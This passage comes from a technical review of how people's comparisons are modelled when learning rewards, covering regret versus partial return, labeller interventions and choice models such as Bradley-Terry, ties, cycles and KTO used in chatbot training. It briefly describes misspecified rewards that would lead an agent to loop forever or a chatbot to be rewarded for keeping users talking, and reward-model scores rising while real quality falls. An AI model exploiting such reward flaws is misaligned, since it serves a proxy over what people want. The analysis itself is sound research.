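A planner that treats these values as rewards delivers promptly. From Far, driving forward and delivering earns a total of −3, and each turn of waiting first lowers the total by 1. From Near, delivering earns 2, while backing up and returning before the delivery earns 0. But a program that treats the same values as advantages and acts greedily waits at Far forever. Both programs assume the wrong response model and have the same likelihood, but only the planner produces a good policy.

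The same argument applies to the delivery subjects' average weights, at least for pairs with a shared start. On average, the subjects gave the end value 0.94 times the weight of partial return, which amounts to shaping the true reward with 94% of the optimal value. A partial return learner with enough flexibility could therefore get the right policy from people who choose by partial return, by regret or by something in between. Researchers could not infer from its success which of these rules people had used.

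The argument fails if clips start in different states, because the start values no longer cancel. For clips of several steps, there is then generally no g that reproduces the choices. Marklund and Van Roy write that learners assuming partial return or regret do not generally recover a suitable reward from people who choose by bootstrapped return.

A learner that assumes people choose by bootstrapped return can set V to zero to handle people who choose by partial return. It can also learn a suitable reward from people who choose by regret, if the people and the agent both have correct and consistent beliefs about the environment. Good policies from this learner would therefore be weak evidence that people choose by bootstrapped return.

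### When the environment changes

A learned function that produces a good policy on one task may not work after the environment changes. The optimal advantage depends on where actions lead, so a function that works perfectly in place of the reward on one map can be wrong on another.

Suppose the van at Far can also hand its parcel to a courier, which gives a reward of 40 and ends the task. The advantage of using the courier is 40 − 49 = −9, so the van normally drives to the destination itself. Then someone locks the gate between Near and the destination. Trying to deliver now gives a reward of −1 and leaves the van at Near. A planner with the true rewards therefore uses the courier. A planner that uses the old advantages as rewards still gets 0 for driving forward and for every attempt to deliver, which is better than −9, so it sends the van to the locked gate, where it keeps trying to deliver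 forever.

The failure would not occur if the learned function also depended on where each step ends and had the right value for a failed delivery. With the old state values as the potential, that value is −1 + 50 − 50 = −1, so each repeated attempt would lower the total by 1 and the planner would choose the courier. But if no clip in the training data showed a locked gate, the learner would not have learned this value from people's answers.

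Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation to changed dynamics as a reason to learn a reward function, but do not test it. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, a learner that assumed bootstrapped return recovered the reward function efficiently even from choices based on mistaken beliefs about the environment. This suggests that goals can be separated from beliefs about the environment, which is necessary for transfer, but recovering a reward function does not show that it will work after the environment changes.

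The closest evidence from human answers comes from a 2022 test by Knox and colleagues. They applied the learned weights to 100 new maps and found no significant difference between the regret and partial return models. Both models learned weights for events such as hitting a roadblock, which mean the same thing on a new map. To test how well advantage mistaken for reward transfers, researchers would instead have to give each action in each state its own value, change where some actions lead, and plan again without collecting new answers.

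## Testing a model by changing how people are asked or taught

People's answers can change when researchers reword the question or explain the task differently, even if the environment stays the same. A response model that fits one set of answers may therefore describe how people answer one particular question rather than how they compare behaviour in general.

A model can fit people's answers for the wrong reason, and testing it on held-out answers doesn't reveal this, because those answers come from the same conditions. Suppose people in a delivery study favour whichever van ends up closer to the destination on the screen. On an open map, this habit produces nearly the same answers as judging by regret, so both explanations fit. If the researchers then close a road, so that the best route at first leads away from the destination, only people who judge by regret will change their answers.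 Predicting the effect of such a change is a harder test than predicting more answers from the original conditions, because a model that fitted for the wrong reason is likely to fail.

### Three ways to influence the answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues picked a response model, tried to get people to follow it, and compared those people's answers with a control group's. They tested three interventions this way on the delivery task.

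The first was to show people the segment statistic while they compared two segments. They saw either each segment's partial return (its "score") or its regret (its "opportunity cost"), and were not told to use it. Calculating either statistic requires knowing the true rewards, so the researchers regard this approach as a proof of concept.

The training intervention could work in practice. People learned to calculate a statistic, saw a worked example of a preference based on it, and practised on pairs of segments with feedback. The instructions also warned them against using the rival model. For example, they told the partial return group not to pick a path just because the van looked likely to score more later. The final question then named the statistic: "which path has the highest score so far?"

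The mildest intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

In one of two follow-ups, people trained on the delivery task and then gave preferences on the space task, which has different rewards. The other used reworded questions on the map with tunnels, where regret and change in expected return differ. The question meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

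The table shows how often the noiseless version of each target model matched people's answers. The last column shows whether a learner that assumed the target model learned near-optimal driving more often from the influenced group's answers than from the control group's.

| Experiment | Target model | Subjects (influenced, control) | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, influenced | Better learned rewards? |
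|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
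| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |
| Question, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Yes |
| Question, tunnels | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The display experiment has the most subjects, but its groups did not see the same mix of pairs. A second round of data collection, left out of the subject counts, used only pairs in which one segment ends the task early. These pairs provided 21% of the control group's answers and 46% of those from the group that saw partial returns. They are easy to predict, since nearly everyone prefers a delivery to no delivery. The published accuracies appear to combine both rounds, judging by the dataset sizes. If they do, and if the partial return model matches 95% of the answers to these pairs in both groups, the different mix alone would raise the model's accuracy from 48.6% to about 64%, more than half of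 the reported increase.

### What training changed

The training experiment avoids this problem because every group compared the same 500 pairs. Partial return's accuracy rose by 22 points, more than regret's 15-point lead in the control group. Regret's accuracy started higher and rose by only 7 points. Even after learning an explicit rule and reading it again in the question, people departed from it in about a quarter of their answers.

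The regret group also agreed with its rule more than the partial return group did, with an average rating of 6.3 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). This fits the finding that untrained people's preferences are closer to the regret model.

The evidence for the 7-point gain is weak. The answers came from ten people per group, but the statistical tests treat each answer as independent. Even on that assumption, a standard test on the published accuracies gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03, not the reported 0.0025. The researchers also filtered the groups unevenly, removing 9 of 19 people from both the control and partial return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Unlike the regret group, which kept almost everyone, the control group was left with only people who understood the task without extra help.

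Partial return training made people's answers more predictable but led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor driving to the constant that partial return cannot identify. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a segment that ended early. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one van delivers early and the other keeps driving, the partial return learner did better with every group's answers, while the regret learner's results hardly changed. This explains why partial return did badly in general, but not why it did worse with the trained group than with the control group. Perhaps people in the control group cared where the van was heading, so their answers contained more information about the destination.

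The partial return learner did well with answers from the regret-trained group. The researchers suggest that it may have learned the optimal advantage and used it as a reward. But the learned reward again had too few weights to represent the optimal advantage, so something else probably explains the result.

### Training that did not carry over

An engineer would want to train people once on a practice task with known rewards, then ask for their preferences on a task whose rewards nobody has written down. The space task tested whether training carries over to another task, but not to one with unwritten rewards. Partial return training carried over, with accuracy rising from 60.0% to 86.3%, but regret training had no measurable effect.

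Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and people had to learn a second task straight afterwards. The regret group reported more difficulty focusing than the partial return group (2.4 against 1.2 out of 7) and less confidence in their ability to calculate the statistic (4.6 against 6.0). The regret group still agreed with their rule more (6.6 against 4.8). The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret intuitively, since untrained people already come close to it without calculating anything.

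They also say that regret had less room to improve because the control group followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return. That may be true of the cross-entropy loss, but not of accuracy, which was 73% for regret in the control group and 86% for partial return in the trained group.

The learned rewards improved after regret training, even though people's answers did not fit the regret model any better. With ten people per group, this could be due to chance. Or training may have changed answers to the few pairs that matter most for the policy, which would barely change an average over all pairs.

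### What rewording changed

Asking about "immediate outcomes" raised the partial return model's accuracy by 10 points and significantly lowered its loss (p < 0.05). Asking about "decision-making" had no clear effect on how well the regret model fit, possibly because people already read "Which path do you prefer?" as a question about good decisions. In every group, including the one asked about immediate outcomes, people's answers correlated with how much the van's position had improved.

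The researchers removed 33 of 60 people. They stopped at nine per group because they could not find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the comprehension test before the pool of available people might have changed.

On the map with tunnels, neither question significantly improved the fit to its target. The question meant to encourage change in expected return instead made the answers fit regret significantly better (p < 0.01). The researchers had chosen their original questions by voting on which wording seemed most likely to work, and this result suggests that such intuitions are unreliable. In the control group, change in expected return, which judges by outcomes, matched 67.8% of answers, and regret, which judges by decisions, matched 65.9%. With ten people, this difference is too small to show which model fits better.

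### What labellers believe about the agent

An intervention can also change what people expect of the agent. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car safely. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for error. For example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. The belief-based model predicts that people who expect the car to make mistakes will favour the cautious clip more often.

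The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 per group after attention checks and balancing. They averaged each person's answers, counting only those given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015; effect size, Cliff's delta = 0.31). Assuming no ties, a randomly chosen person who saw the crash would give more cautious answers than a randomly chosen person who saw the safe video about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

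This is good evidence that the videos affected people's answers, but weaker evidence that they did so by changing beliefs about the car. Seeing a crash can also remind people how much they care about safety, which would change their reward function instead of their expectations. To check people's beliefs, the researchers asked which skills the car still needed to learn, then had the language model GPT-4 rate the safety concerns in the answers. It gave the crash group's answers lower ratings. The group's view of the car had apparently changed, but their concern for safety may have changed as well.

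### When it helps to assume a perfect agent

Dandekar and colleagues also describe the ideal belief for labellers as one that leads to the best policy the agent can reach after training on the available comparisons. In the earlier cliff example, labellers who assume perfect driving may teach a clumsy car to take the risky road.

They prove a limit on the damage for a simple case. People compare single actions without noise, and the agent learns a separate action for each state that respects all their answers. If a labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ compared with the ideal belief, then

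return of the learned policy ≥ return of the best learnable policy − δ / (1 − γ)

The error can change the agent's choice in only one state, and the agent loses at most δ on each visit to that state. The discounted number of visits is at most 1 / (1 − γ), so the total loss is at most δ / (1 − γ). For example, if δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 20. If the agent visits the state only once, at the start, the loss is at most 2.

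The proof must also assume that the ideal belief gives the true values of actions under the best learnable policy. By definition, the ideal belief only has to lead to that policy, and a belief that greatly understates the differences between actions can also lead to it. If the labeller misjudges two actions in the same state, the errors can add up, so the bound should be twice as large.

The researchers tested how much beliefs matter in a less restricted case by simulating an agent that crosses a grid with cliffs and sometimes moves at random. The simulated labeller assumed a rate of random moves that could be wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

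| Rate the labeller assumed | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Assuming a perfect agent worked best when the agent moved at random 0% or 10% of the time, but worked less well than the correct belief when it moved at random 30% or 50% of the time. The researchers conclude that assuming a perfect agent is often a mistake. In this grid, however, the loss from that mistake was only 0.37 for the 30% agent and 1.09 for the 50% agent. Wrongly assuming that a perfect agent moves at random half the time led to a loss of 4.45. A labeller who knew nothing about the agent would have done best to assume it was perfect.

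### Describing people or instructing them

These experiments suggest that a ranking of response models by how well they describe people's answers holds for a particular way of asking. In the training experiment, changing the explanation and question changed partial return's accuracy by more than the gap between the two models in the control group. After partial return training, plots show the answers dividing mostly by partial return, not by regret as the original delivery study would suggest. Anyone claiming that people compare segments by regret therefore needs to specify what the participants were told and asked.

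Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that researchers can choose a response model because it is easy to compute, needs few answers or comes with guarantees, and then help people answer the way the model assumes. This would be useful even with a perfect description of how people naturally answer, since that description might be too complicated to learn from.

One objection is that if researchers coach people until their answers fit the model, a good fit no longer shows that the answers reflect what people want. The researchers reply that they change only how people use their reward function to answer, not the reward function itself. For example, someone who wants prompt deliveries can still correctly report which van has earned more so far.

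The reply is reasonable in principle, but the experiments cannot confirm it because the researchers supplied the reward function. A person asked for "the highest score so far" can answer perfectly by adding up the official rewards, whatever they want themselves. If they hate seeing the van hit roadblocks, they have no reason to mention it. In a real application, such training might make people better at reporting the values in the instructions but worse at reporting their own.

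The researchers also considered whether the interventions had merely taught people the rewards better. They argue that one group's answers should then have had the lowest loss under both models. Instead, in the three main experiments, each model best fitted the answers of the group that the researchers had steered towards it. This is good evidence that the interventions affected how people compared segments, but it doesn't show that the same interventions would leave people's own goals unchanged.

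One could test whether training changes people's goals by having participants with goals of their own answer under both kinds of training, then learning a reward function from each set of answers with the model that matches the training. If training does not change their goals, the two reward functions should lead to similar behaviour wherever the answers are informative enough.

Changing labellers' beliefs about an agent raises a similar concern. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limits and showing them recordings of its current behaviour between rounds of training. They don't count this as manipulation if the recordings are representative. Hiding the agent's failures would also change labellers' answers, but by giving them false beliefs about the agent.

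### A precedent from school subsidies

The economists Todd and Wolpin (2003) used a randomised policy change to test a model of behaviour that they had fitted without it. Their paper, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, was published as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006). The programme, PROGRESA, paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. Its evaluation randomly assigned 320 villages to receive payments and 186 to serve as controls.

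In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each older child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. They fitted it to families in the control villages, and to families in the other villages before the payments began. None of these families had received a subsidy, but the wages their children could earn varied. A child who attends school gives up a wage, so that wage is part of the cost of school. If a child could earn 100 pesos and the subsidy is 40, school costs the family roughly as much as it would if the child could earn only 60 and there were no subsidy. Todd and Wolpin could therefore use the families' responses to wages to predict their responses to a subsidy.

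The predictions for children aged 12 to 15 were close. The model predicted that 74.9% of girls in subsidised families would attend school, and 74.4% did. For boys, the figures were 77.1% and 76.3%.

Predicting the effect of the subsidy is a stricter test than predicting the level of attendance, because most of these children would have attended anyway. For girls in the villages that later received payments, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points, within the range of experimental estimates (7.9 to 10.3). For boys, it predicted a similar increase, but the measured increase was smaller and usually not significantly different from zero. A model can predict attendance with the subsidy correctly but still get the effect wrong if it is wrong about attendance without the subsidy, which this model tended to underestimate by a few percentage points.

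Todd and Wolpin did not rely on fit alone because researchers often revise a model until it matches the data, so a good match to those data is weak evidence. They also had a practical reason to test their model, which was that they wanted to use it to compare subsidies that nobody had tried. For example, it predicted that paying only for the sixth grade and above, at the same total cost, would increase the gain in schooling by about 25%.

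### The same test for a response model

To test a response model, the researchers would fit all its parameters to answers collected under one set of conditions, then keep those parameters fixed. They would publish a prediction of how a particular change in the conditions will affect people's choices, randomly assign new people to the old or new conditions, and compare the predicted difference with the actual one.

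In the earlier van example, one segment heads towards the destination and the other heads away from it. Suppose a gate closes just in front of the destination, so the only remaining route leads the other way and takes seven moves from the start. Heading away is now optimal, and heading towards the destination has a regret of 4, but the rewards within the two segments stay the same.

| Response model | Chance of preferring the van that drives towards the destination, gate open | Gate closed | Predicted change |
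|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Regret, with k = 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Habit of favouring the van closer on the screen | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Regret and the habit fit equally well when the gate is open. Closing it lets the researchers tell them apart, even with only a few dozen people. Some people may overlook the gate, so the researchers should also check that everyone noticed it.

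The intervention studies come close to this test, but their predictions are mostly only about the direction of the effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expected each intervention to move answers towards its target, and chose the best scale for each group afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues expected the crash video to make people more cautious, but did not predict by how much. They could have asked each person how often the car would crash while overtaking, put that estimate into the belief-based model, and predicted the size of the effect.

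Researchers could make a first attempt with published data by fitting the weights on partial return and end value to the delivery answers with and without training, then using the change in weights to predict the effect of the same training on the space task. The prediction would probably be roughly right for partial return, whose accuracy rose by 22 points on the delivery task and 26 on the space task. It would probably be wrong for regret, whose accuracy rose by 7 points on the delivery task and not at all on the space task. To predict the lack of a gain on the space task, a response model would need a term for how hard a statistic is to work out, which neither the partial return nor the regret model has.

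## Choice models in language-model training

When people compare two chatbot replies, both answer the same prompt, and researchers usually treat each whole reply as a single action. This removes most of the difference between partial return and regret. The open question is how a difference in value between the replies affects which one a person chooses. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model, but most of the evidence for them comes from automatic labels or from language models trained with them, and little comes from people's choices.

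### A reply as a single step

The prompt x is the state and the reply y is the action. As Liu and colleagues note, many RLHF methods treat each prompt as an independent task that ends after one reply. Partial return and regret then give the same difference between two replies, as they do for any two deterministic segments that start in the same state and end the task. If the best possible reply is worth 10 and the two being compared are worth 7 and 5, their regrets are 3 and 5, so the first is better by 2 on both measures.

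The models can still differ in a longer conversation. Suppose a user writes that their laptop won't start. One reply guesses that the battery is dead, which is worth 2 immediately and 3 more later. Another asks whether any lights come on, which is worth nothing immediately but 8 later. The guess is ahead by 2 on partial return, which counts only the immediate value, but the question is ahead by 3 on regret, which also takes the later value into account.

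### Reading the scores as advantages

In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues use this difference to reinterpret the training of ChatGPT and similar systems. Engineers use people's choices to fit a score for each reply, which they call a reward. They then train the chatbot to give high-scoring replies without considering later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained, because an agent in a task with several steps should normally add up its rewards over the whole task.

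The procedure makes more sense if people choose by regret. The score then approximates the optimal advantage, which takes later turns into account. A chatbot that picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn therefore also does best over the whole conversation. In the laptop example, the question would score 3 higher than the guess, so the chatbot would ask it.

Both readings lead to the same code and the same chatbot, so neither held-out choices nor policy quality can show which is correct. Knox and colleagues offer the advantage reading as a more consistent explanation but do not test it on people's judgements of text. The advantage reading also requires labellers to anticipate how the conversation would continue if every later reply were optimal.

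The distinction would matter if engineers added up the scores over a conversation. The constant that cannot be determined from people's choices could then reward a chatbot for keeping the user talking, just as it could reward the delivery van for continuing to drive. Knox and colleagues regard learning a proper reward function under the regret model as a research challenge for tasks as complex as dialogue, because the program has to keep re-estimating the optimal advantage.

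### Why the choice curve matters

For text, the Bradley-Terry model is

P(A over B) = σ(d), with d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

where r(x, A) is the reward of reply A to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function. The exact shape of this curve affects the policy because engineers usually limit how far training can change the language model. They maximise

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

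where the reference model is usually the language model before preference training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A rather than B by exp(d/β). If β is 1, a lead of 1.1 triples the odds and a lead of 1.8 multiplies them by six. Two choice models can therefore agree on which reply is better and still lead to different policies.

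Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this relationship in reverse. A reply's reward equals β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in a comparison of two replies to that prompt. Engineers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model π directly on people's choices, as in contrastive preference learning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that this expression for the reward does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model, so engineers can replace that model with another.

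### Models that allow ties

Chen and colleagues tried two older models that give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = the rest

Davidson (1970) instead kept the odds of A winning rather than B at exp(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and made ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

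P(A wins) = exp(d/2) / [exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν]

P(tie) = 2ν / [exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν]

A larger ν means more ties. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 30 call the replies equal. For each choice model, the table shows the lead that fits these answers and the factor by which the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B when β is 1.

| Choice model | Inferred lead of A | Odds multiplied by |
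|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, each tie as half a vote for each reply | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Rao-Kupper, α = 0.90 | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties discarded | 1.79 | 6.0 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.61 | 1.79 | 6.0 |

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both fit these answers perfectly, so a single pair is not enough to distinguish them. Researchers would need many pairs that share the same α or ν.

Chen and colleagues tested the models on held-out pairs and measured the quality of the resulting policies. For Chinese-to-English translation, they had a language model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. They then trained language models and checked whether the models' implied leads could separate clear pairs from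 ties in new data. They fixed α and ν so that equally good translations would tie half the time. The table shows the results for β = 0.1, the best of the three values they report.

| Training method | Rule for detecting ties | Clear pairs correct | Ties correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without ties | Rao-Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO with ties | Rao-Kupper | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
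| Rao-Kupper with ties | Rao-Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| DPO without ties | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| DPO with ties | Davidson | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
| Davidson with ties | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

The policy results were more modest. Adding ties to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse. The two tie models avoided this loss with the same ties. They reached about the same quality as DPO without ties while staying closer to the reference model, but did not clearly raise the best achievable quality.

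No person called any of these pairs a tie. In the summary task, the researchers counted a pair as a tie when an earlier DPO model's scores for the two summaries differed only slightly. The results support the tie models only as far as simulated labels can. It is still unknown whether people's own ties follow either formula.

### Cycles and disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, a reply with a higher reward than B must also have a higher reward than anything below B. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives a score to each pair instead of each reply:

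P(A over B) = σ(s(A, B)), with s(A, B) = −s(B, A)

The condition on the right only ensures that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first reply in each of the cycle's three comparisons. A pair score of 1.39 fits every comparison and gives the lowest possible loss, 0.50. If the comparisons are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same reward and has a loss of 0.69, no better than guessing.

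To test this, the researchers built cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot replies rated by a language model. The general preference model predicted these cycles better than a Bradley-Terry model trained from the same base model. The paper also compares the two on a general benchmark and by the win rates of the language models trained with each. The results on the cyclic datasets show that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not how common cycles are in people's choices, because the datasets were built to contain them.

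Cycles also complicate the policy test. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate, the share of comparisons a policy wins, is the only evaluation grounded in the distribution of the preference data. In the example above, a chatbot that always gives reply A wins 80% of the time against one that always gives B, but only 20% against one that always gives C. Its win rate depends on which opponent the researchers choose.

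A cycle in pooled answers does not mean that any individual has cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of people rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Everyone is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A model of differing annotators can describe this by giving each group k its own reward function r_k and a share w_k of the population:

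P(A over B) = Σ w_k σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))

This model and the general preference model can fit the pooled answers equally well. Researchers can tell them apart only if they know who gave each answer. The difference matters for the policy because a chatbot that recognises the groups could give each group its favourite reply.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies the choice of labellers as one influence on a pooled score, and that choice can even reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a short reply by 0.5, and 40% prefer a long one by 3. If each follows the logistic rule, only 39% of all answers favour the short reply, so the pooled score ranks the long one higher although most labellers slightly prefer the short one. If the first group made up 80% of labellers, 51% of answers would favour the short reply and the ranking would flip. This argument concerns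 what a pooled score means and does not test whether a model with separate groups predicts choices better or produces better chatbots.

### KTO and the psychology of gambles

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their alternative from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risky outcomes. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman offered people monetary gambles and asked what certain sum each was worth to them. They proposed that people judge an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z₀:

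v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains

v(z) = −2.25 (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

The numbers are medians across individuals. A gain of $100 has a value of 58 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129, so the loss counts more than twice as much as the gain.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single replies that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. It replaces the dollar amount with r = ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is the language model's average shift from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. The exponent made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues used the logistic function instead:

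value of a desirable reply = λ_D σ(β[r − z₀])

value of an undesirable reply = λ_U σ(β[z₀ − r])

Training maximises the average of these values. The formula keeps the reference point and the weaker response to changes far from it, but by default it omits loss aversion, since λ_D and λ_U are both 1. The researchers recommend giving desirable replies up to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, because greater sensitivity to gains than to losses worked better on most benchmarks.

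Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the value function through the language models trained with it, rather than on human choices. For each training method, human annotators made 214 comparisons between replies from a 7-billion-parameter model and reference replies from a dataset. GPT-4 judged a similar comparison.

| Judge | Win rate after KTO | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 |
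| GPT-4 | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The difference was significant with human judges (p < 0.05) but not with GPT-4, which agreed with individual human judgements only about two thirds of the time. This is reasonable evidence that KTO produced a better chatbot in this setting, but little evidence about whether people value text as they value gambles. The researchers write that people almost certainly value the two differently.

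Their most informative experiment changed the shape of the value function. In one variant, they replaced σ with ln σ. With the default weights, this is the same as assuming that a person marks a reply as desirable with probability σ(β[r − z₀]) and maximising the likelihood of the marks. This makes the variant a proper response model, whereas KTO's own loss is not a likelihood. But the variant scored 42.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 53.5% for KTO and 40.0% for DPO.

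The likely reason is that the methods treat surprising labels differently. If the language model implies a probability of 0.01 for a label, that label affects training about a hundred times as strongly under the likelihood variant as under KTO. Ignoring such labels helps if they are mistakes, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also discard examples that are important but hard to learn. The labels in this experiment were again UltraFeedback's synthetic ones, and the mathematics problems have objectively correct answers, so KTO's advantage there cannot come from a better description of human taste.

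Another of their results suggests that the choice model can matter less than other parts of training. A simplified reinforcement learning method that assigned a reward of +1 to every preferred reply and −1 to every rejected one, without fitting a reward model, performed as well as DPO on six of seven language models. It did worse than DPO on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters.

Later work has adopted KTO mostly for practical reasons. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO's loss to make reasoning models more factual, citing its robustness when one kind of label is much more common than the other. *SLIME* (2026) repeats the claim that KTO matches or exceeds DPO without needing paired replies. These reasons support using KTO as a training method but do not test its account of human value.

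It is unclear whether any study from 2025 or 2026 has compared rival choice models on both held-out human choices and the quality of the resulting policies. The 2024 studies of ties and cycles come close, but their held-out tests used automatic scores or constructed data.

### When training produces new replies

Even if a choice model predicted held-out human choices well, that result would apply only to replies like the ones people had compared. Those replies usually come from the language model before preference training, and the trained model writes different ones.

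The earlier cycle shows how a held-out test can miss the problem. Suppose the original language model gives reply B 90% of the time and replies A and C 5% of the time each. If researchers draw pairs from this model and drop those with two identical replies, only about 3% of the remaining pairs compare A with C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs predicts that 76% of people prefer A to B and 76% prefer B to C, close to the true 80% in both cases. But it predicts that 91% prefer A to C, when only 20% do. Its held-out loss is still 0.54, not far above the minimum of 0.50. If training makes A and C more common, the Bradley-Terry model will be badly wrong on many of the pairs that the trained model produces.

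*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies the general form of this problem. If a reward model cannot match people's judgements everywhere, its best fit depends on which replies are compared. Even unlimited comparisons of the original model's replies may then produce a reward model that is wrong for the trained model's replies. In practice, the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the quality people perceive stagnates or falls.

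Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to produce:

weight = [π_new(A|x) π_new(B|x)] / [π_old(A|x) π_old(B|x)]

If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of six. This weight is a ratio of probabilities, and the probability that people prefer A to B cancels from it because the method assumes that their answer does not depend on which model wrote the replies. The researchers train the language model for a while, refit the reward model with the new pair weights, and then continue training.

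To test the method, they used a large existing reward model in place of people, first to label the training pairs and later to judge how often each trained model's replies beat the dataset's reference replies.

| Language model and task | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
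| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each other row comes from a single run. In a further test, the language model GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements. Three stages of correction raised the win rate in that test from 57.0% to 70.4%. Every version assumed the Bradley-Terry model, so the results do not show which choice model works best on new replies.

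The weights may also have contributed little to the gain. They can vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that the new model is a million times as likely to produce then counts at most 1.4% more than one whose probability has not changed. The method also changes the penalty, which at each stage keeps the new policy close to the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run on summaries, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the penalty raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. In the main experiment, the corrected method's win rates had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points between runs, so the difference between 67.5% and 68.6% could easily be chance.
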